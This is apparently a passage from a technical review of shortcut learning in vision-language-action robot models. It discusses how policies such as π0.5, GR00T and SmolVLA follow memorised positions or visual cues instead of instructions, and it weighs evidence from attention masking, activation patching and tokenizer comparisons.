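*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives a clear example of an instruction shortcut. In a simulated task called "Preparing Morning Coffee", the robot has to choose between two objects, one above the other. Some instructions name the target's position ("top" or "bottom") and others its colour ("red" or "blue"). In the demonstrations with colour words, the red object was at the bottom, but in the test it was at the top. The robot had already learned to reach both positions, so it needed no new movement.

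The table shows how often each model grasped the correct object, in per cent. Being-H0.5 is another recent VLA model.

| Model | "top" | "bottom" | "red" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Being-H0.5 | 100 | 30 | 95 | 45 |
| π0.5 | 65 | 50 | 70 | 35 |

A model that ignored the instruction, or could not tell red from blue, would be right about half the time. GR00T was right only 5% of the time, so it must have distinguished the two words. It had learned to move down in response to "red", even when the red object was at the top. Its vision encoder and language model were frozen during fine-tuning, so it must have learned this association in the layers that connect them to the actions, or in the action head.

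Being-H0.5 instead tends to take the upper object, so it picks the right object for "top" and, in the new layout, for "red", but often the wrong one for "bottom" and "blue".

π0.5 is harder to interpret. It frequently stopped early, and the paper suggests that the word and the image called for opposite movements that cancelled each other out. This remains a conjecture. A robot that stops also grasps neither object, so 50% is too high a baseline for a model that often does so. The published rates are all multiples of five, as they would be with 20 trials per instruction, and guessing could then easily produce any score from 30 to 70%. All four of π0.5's scores lie in that range.

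Poor vision may also cause a robot to grasp the wrong object. When the researchers replaced a red apple with a red block, the policies often grasped the block, though π0.5 correctly refused it in 85% of trials. The paper attributes such errors partly to the small backbones and coarse images that robots need for speed. A VLM with 8 billion parameters scored 27.5 on RefSpatial, a test of locating objects and places in pictures, and its 2-billion-parameter version scored 6.0. Further training on data that included spatial questions raised the small version's score to 29.5, but the score fell to 7.5 when the model received only one 224-by-224-pixel image. These scores do not show that coarse images caused the wrong grasps, because the VLMs were answering questions about pictures rather than controlling a robot. Blurred vision also could not explain why GR00T chose the wrong colour so consistently.

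### The wrong object or a weak grip

A trial may also fail for reasons unrelated to the instruction, such as when the arm reaches the right object but drops it. To distinguish these failures from shortcuts, researchers check both which object the robot tries to grasp and whether it completes the task.

Fang and colleagues did this on a real arm with π0.5. For each scene, they recorded 20 demonstrations of one task and, in most scenes, one demonstration of each of two other tasks. One scene contained three identical cups, and the 20 demonstrations showed the arm picking up the middle one. In another, the 20 demonstrations used a roll of tape, which sat beside a mustard bottle and a tube of Pringles. They tested each instruction ten times. The table shows how many times the arm attempted each object, with the number of completed attempts in brackets.

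| Instruction | Requested object | Familiar object | Third object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left cup | 2 (1) | 8 (8) | 0 |
| Right cup | 3 (3) | 7 (7) | 0 |
| Mustard | 6 (3) | 3 (3) | 1 (0) |
| Pringles | 8 (2) | 0 | 2 (1) |

The arm succeeded in one of ten trials with the left cup and two of ten with the Pringles, but it failed in different ways. In eight of the left-cup trials, it picked up the middle cup without fault. With the Pringles, it usually reached for the right object but failed to pick it up. More practice with the Pringles might help there, whereas for the cups the arm would need demonstrations in which the correct action depends on the words "left" and "right". Ten trials are too few for precise rates, but such a large difference in how the arm failed is unlikely to be due to chance.

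Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, studied the same distinction in simulation, where they could control how strongly an object's name predicted its position. The instruction named one of five objects on a table (an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a large marker), and the arm had to grasp it. At first, each object appeared only within its own small region, about as large as the regions in LIBERO. The researchers then enlarged the regions in steps until any object could be anywhere on the table, and trained a new policy for each setting.

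A separate experiment used small regions again, but each object appeared in three of the five during training. In the test, the object was in one of the other two, so the robot had seen every object and every region but not that combination. The table gives results for SmolVLA, a compact model with 0.45 billion parameters, as percentages of 100 trials.

| Placement of the objects | Grasps the named object | Grasps any object | Ends within 5 cm of the named object |
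|---|---|---|---|
| Regions of 4 × 6 cm | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Regions of 8 × 12 cm | 37 | 48 | 93 |
| Regions of 12 × 16 cm | 41 | 50 | 100 |
| Anywhere on the table | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Three regions per object, known combinations | 44 | 57 | 100 |
| Three regions per object, new combinations | 0 | 31 | 2 |

With new combinations, the arm still grasped something in 31 trials, but never the object named in the instruction. Choosing at random among the five objects would have made about six of those grasps correct. As with GR00T's colour words, a result below chance suggests that the arm was following a learned rule to the wrong place. The rule was more flexible than going to a fixed position, because with known combinations the arm always ended near the named object, which could be in any of three regions. The policy must have used the image to choose between them. It apparently failed to find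 an object only in regions where it had never seen that object before.

Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the policies keep the skill of grasping but lose the ability to select the right object. The results for new combinations support this, but those for the medium and large regions do not. In those regions, the arm nearly always arrived near the right object but grasped nothing in about half of the trials, which looks like a lack of precision. The arm was not simply going to the middle of each region. The middle of a 12 × 16 cm region is within 5 cm of only about 41% of the possible positions, but the arm ended within 5 cm of the object every time.

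When the objects could be anywhere, both grasping and selection were poor. With a single object on the table, SmolVLA grasped it in only 15% of trials. Adding a second object reduced this to 2%, so selection was a further difficulty. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 did not help SmolVLA. π0.5 improved only from 4% to 6%, but the researchers had frozen its backbone and trained just the action expert, so full fine-tuning might have achieved more.

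### A familiar task with small corrections

A policy can closely track the wrong object. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, labelled what π0.5 did in 381 trials with altered LIBERO scenes or instructions. In 69% of them, it followed a familiar behaviour, usually the original task but sometimes another demonstrated task or a mixture of two. It did what the change required, or came close, in 27%, and its movement was incoherent in 4%. Excluding trials in which the familiar behaviour was still correct, the share of familiar behaviour rises to 87%. GR00T-N1.7 behaved similarly, with a familiar behaviour in 73% of trials and a correct or nearly correct one in 14%.

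When the researchers moved the target by 10 cm, the arm followed it. When they swapped two objects, the arm often went for the one now in the target's old place. They then swapped the objects and also shifted the one in the old place. In all nine of these trials, the arm followed the shifted object, although the instruction named the other. Someone watching a video of such a trial could easily think the robot understands its task, because the arm responds so well to what is in front of it.

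Not every policy corrects itself this well. The study of the coffee task also fine-tuned π0.5 on a real arm with 100 demonstrations of putting fruit into a basket. When the target was in a new place, the arm still grasped at coordinates memorised from training. Even in familiar layouts, it often succeeded only if the objects were almost exactly where they had been in the demonstrations.

Shortcuts can also determine the order of steps. In a simulated fast-food task from the same study, the three models learned to pack a burger and then fries, or a burger and then a drink. When asked for fries and a drink, they tended to start with the burger, and success fell from 40–75% on the known sequences to 0–15%. Fang and colleagues saw something similar on their real arm, which had learned to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. It often kept to this order when the instruction reversed it, and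 frequently added the banana when the instruction mentioned only the apple.

A policy can also misjudge from an image how far a task has progressed. The fast-food demonstrations always began with two burgers on the table, and the robot had to pack one before the fries, so a single burger on the table meant that the first step was complete. When a test began with only one burger, the models skipped the burger and went straight to the fries. On the real arm, π0.5 had learned to put a lemon and then a mangosteen into the basket. When the mangosteen was missing, it packed the lemon and then closed its gripper where the mangosteen should have been.

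## Where shortcuts arise inside the network

When a robot reaches for the spot where a spoon used to lie, its network may have failed to find the spoon in the image, or it may have found the spoon and sent the arm to the old spot anyway. Both faults look the same on video, but better object recognition would help only with the first. Researchers tell them apart by altering the flow of information inside the network and watching how the robot's movement changes.

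### How attention masking works

In a transformer, information passes from one token to another only through attention. For a token i and each token j that it could read, a layer computes a score s_ij. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

w_ij = exp(s_ij + M_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik + M_ik).

M_ij is zero for every connection the network normally uses. To stop token i from attending to token j, researchers set M_ij to a very large negative number, which makes the attention weight zero. This is called attention masking, or attention knockout. It leaves the image, the instruction and the network's parameters unchanged.

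Suppose the network reads three tokens to compute a movement: the word "spoon", the image patch with the spoon and the patch with the edge of the counter. Their scores are 2, 1 and 0, so their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If researchers mask the word, the two patches get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Masking therefore removes one source and gives the remaining ones more influence.

Action positions are the tokens that use the image and the instruction to produce a movement. In OpenVLA, these are the action tokens, and in π0.5, they are the positions where the action expert refines its continuous movement.

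### Different backbones, same data

If demonstrations alone determined which shortcuts a model learns, all models trained on the same recordings should fail in the same way. *When Listening Becomes Easier* tested this with Xing and colleagues' swapped-viewpoint setup, using two LIBERO tasks with one camera angle each. A trial counted as a shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer to the other task's bowl.

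The researchers also built variants of SmolVLA, which has a flow-matching action expert, by replacing its backbone, SmolVLM2, with another VLM. Another variant kept SmolVLM2 but started the action expert from random weights. In a second simulation, a two-armed robot had to put a block on the left or right mat, and the background colour predicted the side. The table gives percentages of crossed trials at the largest difference in camera angle, averaged over three training runs.

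| Model | Camera angle: shortcut | Camera angle: success | Background: shortcut | Background: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| SmolVLA, untrained action expert | 17 | 4 | 100 | 0 |
| SmolVLA with SmolVLM1 | 45 | 4 | 100 | 0 |
| π0 | 99 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Models trained on the same data differed in how much they relied on the shortcut, and the backbone's general ability did not predict this. Qwen2.5-VL had the best average benchmark scores of the VLMs compared, but SmolVLA with this backbone often followed the camera angle and seldom succeeded. The variant with PaliGemma, the backbone of π0, was the most prone to the shortcut.

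The backbone only partly explains the shortcuts. In the background test, SmolVLA's shortcut rate rose from 0 to 100% when its action expert had no earlier robot training, even though the backbone was the same. Chance also matters. The 17% in the table has a standard deviation of 28 points, which one run near 50% and two at zero would produce.

SmolVLA avoided the shortcut but still failed at least 90% of the crossed trials. On a real robot, where cup colour and a towel in the background both predicted the task, it followed these cues in 27.5% of crossed trials, while the variant with SmolVLM1 followed them every time.

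### Action margin

Running a robot in hundreds of crossed trials is slow, so the same researchers devised a measure that uses only the network's response to the first image of a trial. They average the last layer's activations over the action positions and call the resulting vector h. They also compute the average h for each of the two combinations of instruction and camera angle in the training data.

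A crossed test shares its instruction with one of these combinations and its camera angle with the other. If c_task is the average list for the combination with the same instruction, and c_cue the one for the combination with the same angle, the action margin is

m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖.

The margin is positive when the network's state is closer to the state that accompanied the cue, and negative when it is closer to the state for the instructed task. It always lies between −1 and 1, because two sides of a triangle cannot differ in length by more than the length of the third.

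Suppose the two averages are 4 units apart. In one crossed test, h is 5 units from c_task and 3 from c_cue, so m = (5 − 3)/4 = 0.5. In the opposite crossing, h is 4.5 units from c_task and 1.5 from c_cue, so m = 0.75. The model's action margin is the mean of these two values, about 0.63, so we would expect the robot to follow the camera angle.

The researchers compared the margin with the shortcut rate for seven models at three differences in camera angle, giving 21 cases. Kendall's τ was 0.83, where 1 means the two measures put all pairs in the same order and −1 means they always disagree. The paper gives a probability of about one in seven million that such agreement would arise by chance. That figure treats the 21 cases as independent, although each model appears three times, but the agreement is still strong. The margin can only detect a cue that the tester already suspects, because someone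 has to construct the crossed combination.

### Early cues and later corrections

Action margin also makes it possible to see which layers push a model towards the cue. At one layer at a time, the researchers masked the attention from the action positions to the image, to the instruction, to the robot's state or to the other action positions. They then computed

Δm = m(full network) − m(with masking).

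If masking the image at some layer lowers the margin from 0.5 to 0.2, Δm is 0.3, and the image was pushing the movement towards the cue at that layer. A negative Δm means the masked source was correcting the shortcut.

In π0, SmolVLA and SmolVLA with SmolVLM1, the image pushed the action positions towards the cue in the early layers. In SmolVLA, later layers drew on the instruction and largely reversed this push. In the models more prone to the shortcut, the correction was weak or in the wrong direction. A network can register the camera angle and still be robust if later layers give the instruction more influence over the movement. This finding led to a training method called task scrubbing, which makes the visual cue less convenient to use.

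The layer-by-layer analysis covers only models with a separate action expert, and it would need changes to work on a network that generates one token after another. MiniVLA, which outputs action tokens, followed the camera angle in every crossed trial in at least two of three runs, but nobody has used this method to show that the cue takes the same path in a token-based model.

A related measure, language share, compares the shift in the last layer when only the instruction changes (S_L) with the shift when only the visual cue changes (S_V). Both are measured along the line between the two training averages, and the share is |S_L| / (|S_L| + |S_V|). If S_L is 3 units and S_V is 1, the share is 0.75. During ordinary training, the share did not rise enough to prevent shortcuts, and in some models it fell.

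Even a model with a high language share can behave wrongly. When the researchers penalised attention to the image during training, the share exceeded 90% in every model, but π0 still followed the camera angle in 68% of crossed trials and π0.5 in 79%. Measurements taken inside a network at the first image can help compare models, but they cannot replace running the robot.

### Six models with moved objects and changed requests

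The camera angle is a cue outside the objects. Zhang and colleagues studied memorised object positions, using five LIBERO tasks in which the arm puts a grocery item in a basket. They recorded the object or place where the gripper first closed, so that a weak grip would not count as a failure to find the target.

In one test, the researchers swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction the same, which exposes either kind of shortcut. In the other, they left the scene unchanged and requested a different object. They chose scenes where that object was not in its training position, so that the two shortcuts would lead to different places. The table gives percentages of 200 trials, or 100 for OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA.

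| Model | Moved object: reaches it | Moved object: goes to old place | New request: place of usual task | New request: requested object's training place | New request: reaches the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 0 | 100 | 83.5 | 15 | 0 |
| π0 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |
| π0 with FAST tokens | 0 | 99.5 | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0 |
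| π0.5 | 21 | 60.5 | 18 | 78.5 | 1 |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA base their actions on the scene. The three π models mostly respond to the instruction by moving to a memorised place. SmolVLA was the model least affected by camera angle in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, but here it does the scene's usual task in five out of six trials, so resistance to one cue evidently does not carry over to others.

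Only π0.5 ever reached the moved object. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues measured the attention from the tokens of an object's name to each patch of the main camera image. In PaliGemma, the backbone of all three π models, this attention moves with the object. It also did so in π0.5, where the share on a wine bottle's new position rose from 0 to 30% when the researchers moved the bottle. In π0 and its FAST version, the attention did not follow the bottle.

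Across nine objects, π0.5's name attention on the moved object was 6.4 times the image average when the instruction named that object. It was 1.3 times the average when the instruction named something else, so the object's conspicuousness alone does not explain the higher figure. In the other models for which the researchers measured name attention, it was between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average when the instruction named the moved object.

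The difference between the π models existed before they were fine-tuned on LIBERO, so it must have arisen during their earlier robot training. π0.5 was trained on captions and questions about images alongside robot data, which may have preserved its ability to match names to objects. The models' training also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show that this was the cause.

π0.5 thus appears to locate the object, but its arm usually goes to the old place. In the test with a new request, its name attention was 4.5 times the image average on the requested object and 2.3 times on whatever stood at the training place, yet the gripper went to the training place in 157 of 200 trials.

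### Two routes from instruction to movement

High attention to an object does not prove that the network uses the object's position. Zhang and colleagues therefore masked the two routes by which an instruction can affect the movement in π0.5. In the grounding route, image tokens attend to the instruction, and the action positions then attend to the image tokens. In the direct route, the action positions attend to the instruction.

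If the network did not use grounding, blocking the grounding route would not change how often the arm reaches a moved object. If the direct route competed with grounding, the arm would reach correctly more often when the direct route was blocked. The table counts outcomes in 200 trials with moved objects.

| Blocked route | Reaches the moved object | Goes to the old place | Completes the task |
|---|---|---|---|
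| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The researchers did not count reaches in two of the five tasks, because the moved object stood where other objects had stood in training and a policy could have found it by going to a familiar place. This is why completed tasks could outnumber counted reaches. With the excluded reaches included, blocking the direct route raises the number of reaches from 43 to 104.

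Grounding already guides some of π0.5's movements, since the model makes no counted reaches without the grounding route. The direct route moves the arm towards the old place and often overrides grounding. A repeat with 250 trials per condition gave the same pattern. The model made 35 counted reaches normally, none without the grounding route and 71 without the direct route.

In the last row, both routes are blocked, so no information from the instruction can affect the movement. The arm still went to the old place in 86 trials. The familiar scene must therefore cause some of the errors by itself, even in a model that mostly follows the instruction.

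Ordinary tests miss this conflict because, when an object is in its usual place, finding it and recalling that place produce the same movement. With the objects in their training places, π0.5 reached the requested one in all 200 trials when nothing was blocked, and in 199 of 200 after the researchers blocked the direct route. In the larger repeat, it reached the object in 249 of 250 trials with the direct route blocked and in 213 with the grounding route blocked.

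To check what the direct route carries, Zhang and colleagues had the image tokens read the instruction for a task with orange juice while the action positions read the instruction for another object. In 16 of 50 trials, the gripper went to where that other object had been in training. It never did so when the action positions read the original instruction or none. When they read the other object's instruction and the grounding route was also blocked, the gripper went there in all 50 trials. Masking shows that the direct route matters, and swapping the instruction shows that part of what it carries is a memorised location.

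Hiding only the object's name from the action positions barely changed the number of reaches, from 29 to 30, so the shortcut does not depend on those positions attending to the name directly. The remaining words can still convey which object is meant, because instruction tokens in π0.5 attend to one another before the action positions attend to them.

π0 works differently. Blocking its direct route changed almost nothing, and the gripper went to the old place in 198 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the image lowered that number to 126, but many of the other trials ended at another familiar place. The image tokens of π0 seem to pass on memorised places instead of the object's present position, so the name "grounding route" describes what this route does in π0.5 but not in π0.

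Even π0.5 does not locate every object well. Its attention hardly distinguished a bottle of barbecue sauce from other objects, and neither strengthening the grounding route nor weakening the direct one improved its reach for the sauce in the exchange test. Zhang and colleagues used these findings to build a correction called pathway-separated guidance, which makes both adjustments while the model generates a movement.

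Success also depended on how far the target had moved. In another set of scenes, with ten grocery items, π0.5 reached 179 of 200 targets moved less than 20 cm, 16 of 143 moved 20 to 30 cm, and none of 246 moved farther. The action positions attended more to an object when the gripper was near it, especially in the wrist camera's view. This may explain why Chen and colleagues saw the arm follow small shifts but not exchanges of objects. Vision can correct a movement near its end, after the instruction has already determined the destination.

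### When masking breaks the network

If performance drops after masking, the robot may have needed the blocked information, or the network may be unable to cope with the altered input. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) report results that help to separate these explanations. They blocked attention in every layer of π0.5 and OpenVLA on the ordinary LIBERO tasks. Their version of the grounding block blocks attention between image and instruction tokens in both directions. The table gives π0.5's success rates in per cent, from 200 trials per suite.

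| Blocked in π0.5 | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.5 | 99.5 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| Action positions reading the instruction | 99.0 | 98.0 | 96.5 | 39.0 |
| Image and instruction reading each other | 77.0 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
| Both of the above | 70.5 | 46.0 | 10.5 | 71.5 |
| Action positions reading the image | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

In three suites, π0.5 does not need the direct route, which agrees with the result from Zhang and colleagues. In the Goal suite, where the starting image does not reveal the task, success falls to about chance when the image and instruction tokens cannot attend to each other.

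With both kinds of block in place, π0.5's success rates are within three points of those Fang and colleagues obtained by deleting the instruction, except on Object, where blocking gives a rate about 11 points lower. The broad agreement between the two laboratories' results suggests that the combined mask removes the instruction and little else.

Results on the Long suite show that masking can be misleading. π0.5 succeeds in 71.5% of trials when the whole instruction is blocked, but in only 39% or 0% when one route stays open. Missing information cannot explain the lower scores, because the model does better with less of it. Blocking only part of the instruction seems to put the network into a state that never occurred in training.

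OpenVLA's results should be read with the same caution. When a mask stopped its action tokens from attending to the text, success fell to zero in all four suites, although OpenVLA-OFT, its direct descendant, completes 69% of the tasks without an instruction. In OpenVLA, the text tokens follow the image and take up information from it before the action tokens attend to them, so the mask removes some image information along with the instruction. Masking does not in itself damage the model, however, because blocking a single line-break token lowered success by only 0.4 points.

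Shi and colleagues therefore treat masking as a test of whether a network needs a route under one particular intervention, and they warn against equating the resulting failures with failures in unfamiliar surroundings. An improvement is stronger evidence than a failure, because a damaged network is unlikely to start finding moved objects by accident. The rises from 29 to 64 reaches and from 15 to 81 completed tasks are therefore more informative than the fall to zero.

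Masking also cannot separate the two routes perfectly. In π0.5, the instruction tokens have already attended to the image when the action positions attend to them, so the direct route contains some visual information. Zhang and colleagues add that image tokens may encode memorised places as well as present positions. They ran all of their trials in simulation with one robot arm.

### Copying activations from one run to another

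Another way to study a network is to train a small classifier to predict the requested object from the network's activations, the numbers it computes inside each layer. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that this prediction often succeeds in policies that still move the arm to the original object.

Activation patching tests what the network acts on. Researchers run the model on two inputs, such as "pick up the apple" and "pick up the banana", and copy some activations from the banana run into the apple run. If the arm turns towards the banana, those activations are enough to redirect it. Masking, by contrast, only shows what happens when information is missing. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) extended patching from a single moment to whole episodes by replacing the activations at every step.

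Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, ran more than 775,000 such interventions on π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, three models with continuous action experts. They measured how far the predicted path moved towards the path for the other object, as a fraction of the distance between the two paths. If the two paths end 10 cm apart and patching shifts the predicted path 3.5 cm towards the other, the effect is about 0.35.

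Patching the target's name in the early and middle layers changed which object the arm selected. In later layers, other text tokens carried the object's location, and in π0.5 some image tokens did too. The action expert got most of this information from a narrow band of layers. Replacing the information it took from three neighbouring layers moved the path by over 70% of the distance in π0.5, close to 70% in MolmoBot and over 40% in MolmoAct2.

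Wulff and Cangelosi found that language influences the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 at different layers. In GR00T, the influence is concentrated in early layers that read from the backbone, while in π0.5 it is spread over the earliest layers and a few later ones. A faster method that estimates the effect of patching from gradients agreed well with real patching for GR00T but not for π0.5, so researchers cannot assume that it will work on every model.

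Swann and colleagues patched only the first moment of each episode, so they checked the result by removing connections and running complete tasks. MolmoBot, trained with only 3 of the 36 connections between its backbone and action expert, succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated trials, compared with 46.9% for the full model. A version fine-tuned to use only layer 12, which is outside the important band, reached 17.8%. On a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in 67 of 100 trials with 3 of its 18 connections and in 64 with all of them. These tests confirm where the action expert gets its information, but a memorised position could pass through the same layers as the object's true position.

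## Whether the token format itself causes shortcuts

The case against action tokens starts with how RT-2 learns. The model produces words and movements with the same weights and learns both with the same loss. The symbols it reuses for movements have no motor meaning beforehand, so it has to learn their meaning from the demonstrations. Because certain scenes accompany certain movements in the demonstrations, the tokens become tied to the scene as well as the movement, much as the word "beach" in captions becomes tied to blue sky.

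These premises describe RT-2 fairly well. But the tokens are to blame only if a model with continuous outputs would learn fewer shortcuts from the scene when trained on the same recordings.

### Shared weights and a shared loss

Shortcuts do not require action tokens. π0 has an action expert that gives movements their own weights and loss, which should help if sharing these with words causes the problem. π0-FAST instead writes movements as tokens on the same backbone. When Zhang and colleagues requested a different object in an unchanged scene, π0 went to that object's training location in 197 of 200 trials, and π0-FAST did so in 191. Diffusion Policy, which has continuous outputs, also learned the viewpoint shortcut in experiments by Xing and colleagues.

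A further test of the two π0 models suggests that tokens do not make shortcuts more frequent. In LIBERO's Goal suite, Zhang and colleagues moved the bowl, the cream cheese and the wine bottle to six new places each and left the old places empty. The table shows how often the gripper first closed on the moved object, in per cent.

| Distance moved | Trials per model | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
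| Less than 20 cm | 40 | 42.5 | 80 |
| 20 to 30 cm | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| More than 30 cm | 100 | 0 | 3 |

In the Goal suite of LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that moves the target but keeps the instruction the same, π0-FAST, which outputs actions as tokens, reached the target in 48.6% of trials, compared with 22.8% for π0. But π0 completed more tasks, 14.0% compared with 4.6%. π0-FAST seems better at finding a moved object but worse at handling it. Both were released models whose earlier training may have differed in more than the output format, so the comparison cannot show that tokens caused the higher rate of reaching the target.

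### The same correlation under two losses

The best-supported premise is that scenes and movements are correlated in robot data, but that correlation exists in the recordings before anyone chooses an action format. The token format would cause shortcuts only if training with its loss made models learn the correlation more readily than training with other action formats.

The linear example of Xing and colleagues offers a way to check this. There, the correct action was −1 or +1, the irrelevant factor v was always three times the relevant factor u, and training with squared error gave v three times the weight. Now suppose that the model chooses between two tokens, one for each action, and gives the token for +1 the probability

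p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ω₁u + ω₂v))).

With cross-entropy, each correction to ω₂ is three times as large as the correction to ω₁. If both weights start at zero, ω₂ therefore stays three times as large as ω₁ throughout training, as it does with squared error. When the scenes are swapped, so that u = 1 comes with v = −3, the sum in the exponent is ω₁ − 9ω₁ = −8ω₁, which is negative, so the model gives the wrong token the higher probability.

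Regression training stops at weights of 0.1 and 0.3, where its predictions are exact, but cross-entropy keeps raising both weights because the probability of the correct token can always get closer to 1. In the swapped scene, the correct token has a probability of 31% at weights of 0.1 and 0.3, but less than 2% at 0.5 and 1.5. In this example, tokens lead to the same shortcut with more confidence. Like the original example, this calculation cannot predict what a VLA model will do, but it shows that cross-entropy does not inherently favor the irrelevant cue.

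### Symbols without a motor meaning

Rare tokens lack a motor meaning. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's VLM Gemma 3 before any robot training and found that it gave much higher probabilities to movements described in ordinary language than to movements written as its least likely tokens.

Their model, VLM2VLA, therefore writes movements in ordinary language. It first names a subtask, then describes the rough direction of movement, then lists the distances in normal digits. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 to rewrite demonstrations from the BridgeV2 dataset in this form. They trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on these with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. They trained a second version the same way on the same data, but replaced the digits 0 to 9 with ten rare tokens.

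In one test, a real arm had to pick up whichever object lay above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character absent from the robot data. The object and its location varied, and other objects and a NASA logo served as distractions. The version with ordinary digits succeeded in 60% of 30 trials and the version with rare tokens in 30%. A difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The rare-token version also did worse with instructions in Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi. The plans it wrote before moving named the right object less often, so the choice of action symbols seems to have affected how the model used its other knowledge.

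Tests with ordinary questions about images showed that that knowledge was still there. The table gives scores on three standard benchmarks: MMMU (college-level problems), TextVQA (text in photographs) and ChartQA (charts).

| Model | MMMU | TextVQA | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 before robot training | 46.0 | 68.9 | 55.1 |
| Trained with ordinary digits | 42.7 | 64.9 | 58.3 |
| Trained with rare tokens | 45.9 | 64.2 | 41.8 |

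The two versions retained similar abilities, except on ChartQA. Hancock and colleagues therefore attribute most of the protection against forgetting to LoRA. They argue that the unfamiliar symbols make it harder for the model to use the retained knowledge for control.

This result supports the premise about unfamiliar symbols but undermines the conclusion about tokens. The more successful version also outputs tokens, and it represents movements in a form closer to ordinary text than RT-2 does. If closeness to words caused the problem, that version should have done worse. A continuous action head has no prior motor meaning either, because its weights start random. Hancock and colleagues did not compare either version with such a head. They also measured success without testing whether the failed trials followed a cue from the demonstrations.

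Writing movements as text also has practical drawbacks. VLM2VLA took a median of 6.1 seconds to generate each group of movements. It cannot rotate the gripper, and it depends on Gemini 2.5 Pro to determine when a subtask is complete.

### What tokenization removes from a movement

The token format itself does cause some effects, because a tokenizer may lose differences between movements that matter to the instruction. In *Lost in Reconstruction*, Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026) studied this with verbs. They took 27,271 demonstrations from BridgeV2 and trained small networks to guess the verb in each instruction from the recorded movement. The instructions use 17 verbs, such as "push", "fold" and "sweep".

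The verbs have an entropy of 2.72 bits. Given continuous movements, the network had an average loss of 1.46 bits on unseen demonstrations, so the movement supplied 1.26 bits of information about the verb. The first and last images together supplied 1.48 bits. With the movement as well, the total was 1.54, so the movement added 0.06 bits that the network did not get from the images.

The researchers then replaced the movements with tokens. Every conventional tokenizer lost information about the verb, and higher compression generally lost more. The table shows how well the networks recognised verbs, measured by macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives every verb equal weight. Equal weighting matters because "move" and "put" account for 65% of the demonstrations.

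| Form of the movement | Correct verb | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous values | 58.0% | 53.0 |
| 256 bins per value | 50.7% | 43.1 |
| FAST, vocabulary of 256 | 51.1% | 34.8 |
| Learned codebook | 52.7% | 34.8 |

Li and colleagues' conclusion that tokenization erodes the link between verbs and movements is probably too strong for bins. Software can turn bin numbers back into nearly the original movement, so most of the information must still be present. It was evidently harder for the network to extract from the numbers, and the same may be true for a VLA model. The more compressed formats are more likely to have lost information permanently.

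Such a loss can weaken a model's reason to use the instruction. Let c be the tokens computed from an action a, ℓ the instruction and v the image. Because c contains nothing about the instruction that a lacks,

I(c; ℓ | v) ≤ I(a; ℓ | v).

The instruction can never help more in predicting the tokens than in predicting the original movement, and it may help less if the tokenizer loses differences between movements. Any usable tokenizer will distinguish reaching for a spoon on the left from reaching for a mug on the right, because the movements are so different. The difference between pushing an object and sliding it is easier to lose. Tokenization is therefore a plausible cause of confusion between verbs, but a poor explanation for an arm that goes to the wrong object.

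To test the effect on control, Li and colleagues trained three MiniVLA policies that differed only in the tokenizer. Two of the tokenizers used learned codebooks of the same design, but one of them, SALT, was also trained so that a frozen VLM could reconstruct the instruction from its codes. The third was FAST. Over 96 simulated trials per policy, the success rate was 71.9% with SALT, 42.7% with the ordinary codebook and 31.2% with FAST.

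Better verb information may not be the reason for this gain. SALT's tokens scored 39.1 on macro-F1, compared with 37.3 for the ordinary codebook. The gap was wider, 43.7 to 38.3, in the trained policies' internal representations of the tokens. But three of the four test tasks involved putting an object somewhere and the fourth was stacking blocks, so success hardly depended on distinguishing verbs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a causal mechanism. They also did not train a policy with a continuous head, so we cannot tell from their success rates whether tokens are worse than continuous outputs.

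### Differences between tokenizers

*ActionCodec* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found large differences between tokenizers when it trained the same 2.2-billion-parameter VLM, SmolVLM2, on LIBERO with several action formats. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Format | Goal suite | Average of four suites |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers as raw text | 30.8 | 49.6 |
| 1,000 bins per value | 27.4 | 53.4 |
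| FAST | 89.2 | 90.6 |
| ActionCodec | 95.4 | 95.5 |

With binned actions, Dong and colleagues' model succeeded in 71.0% of trials on the Object suite but only 27.4% on Goal, where it needs the instruction to identify the task. The binning scheme itself cannot be what prevented the model from following instructions, because VLA-0, the model they took it from, scores 96.2% on Goal and 94.7% on average.

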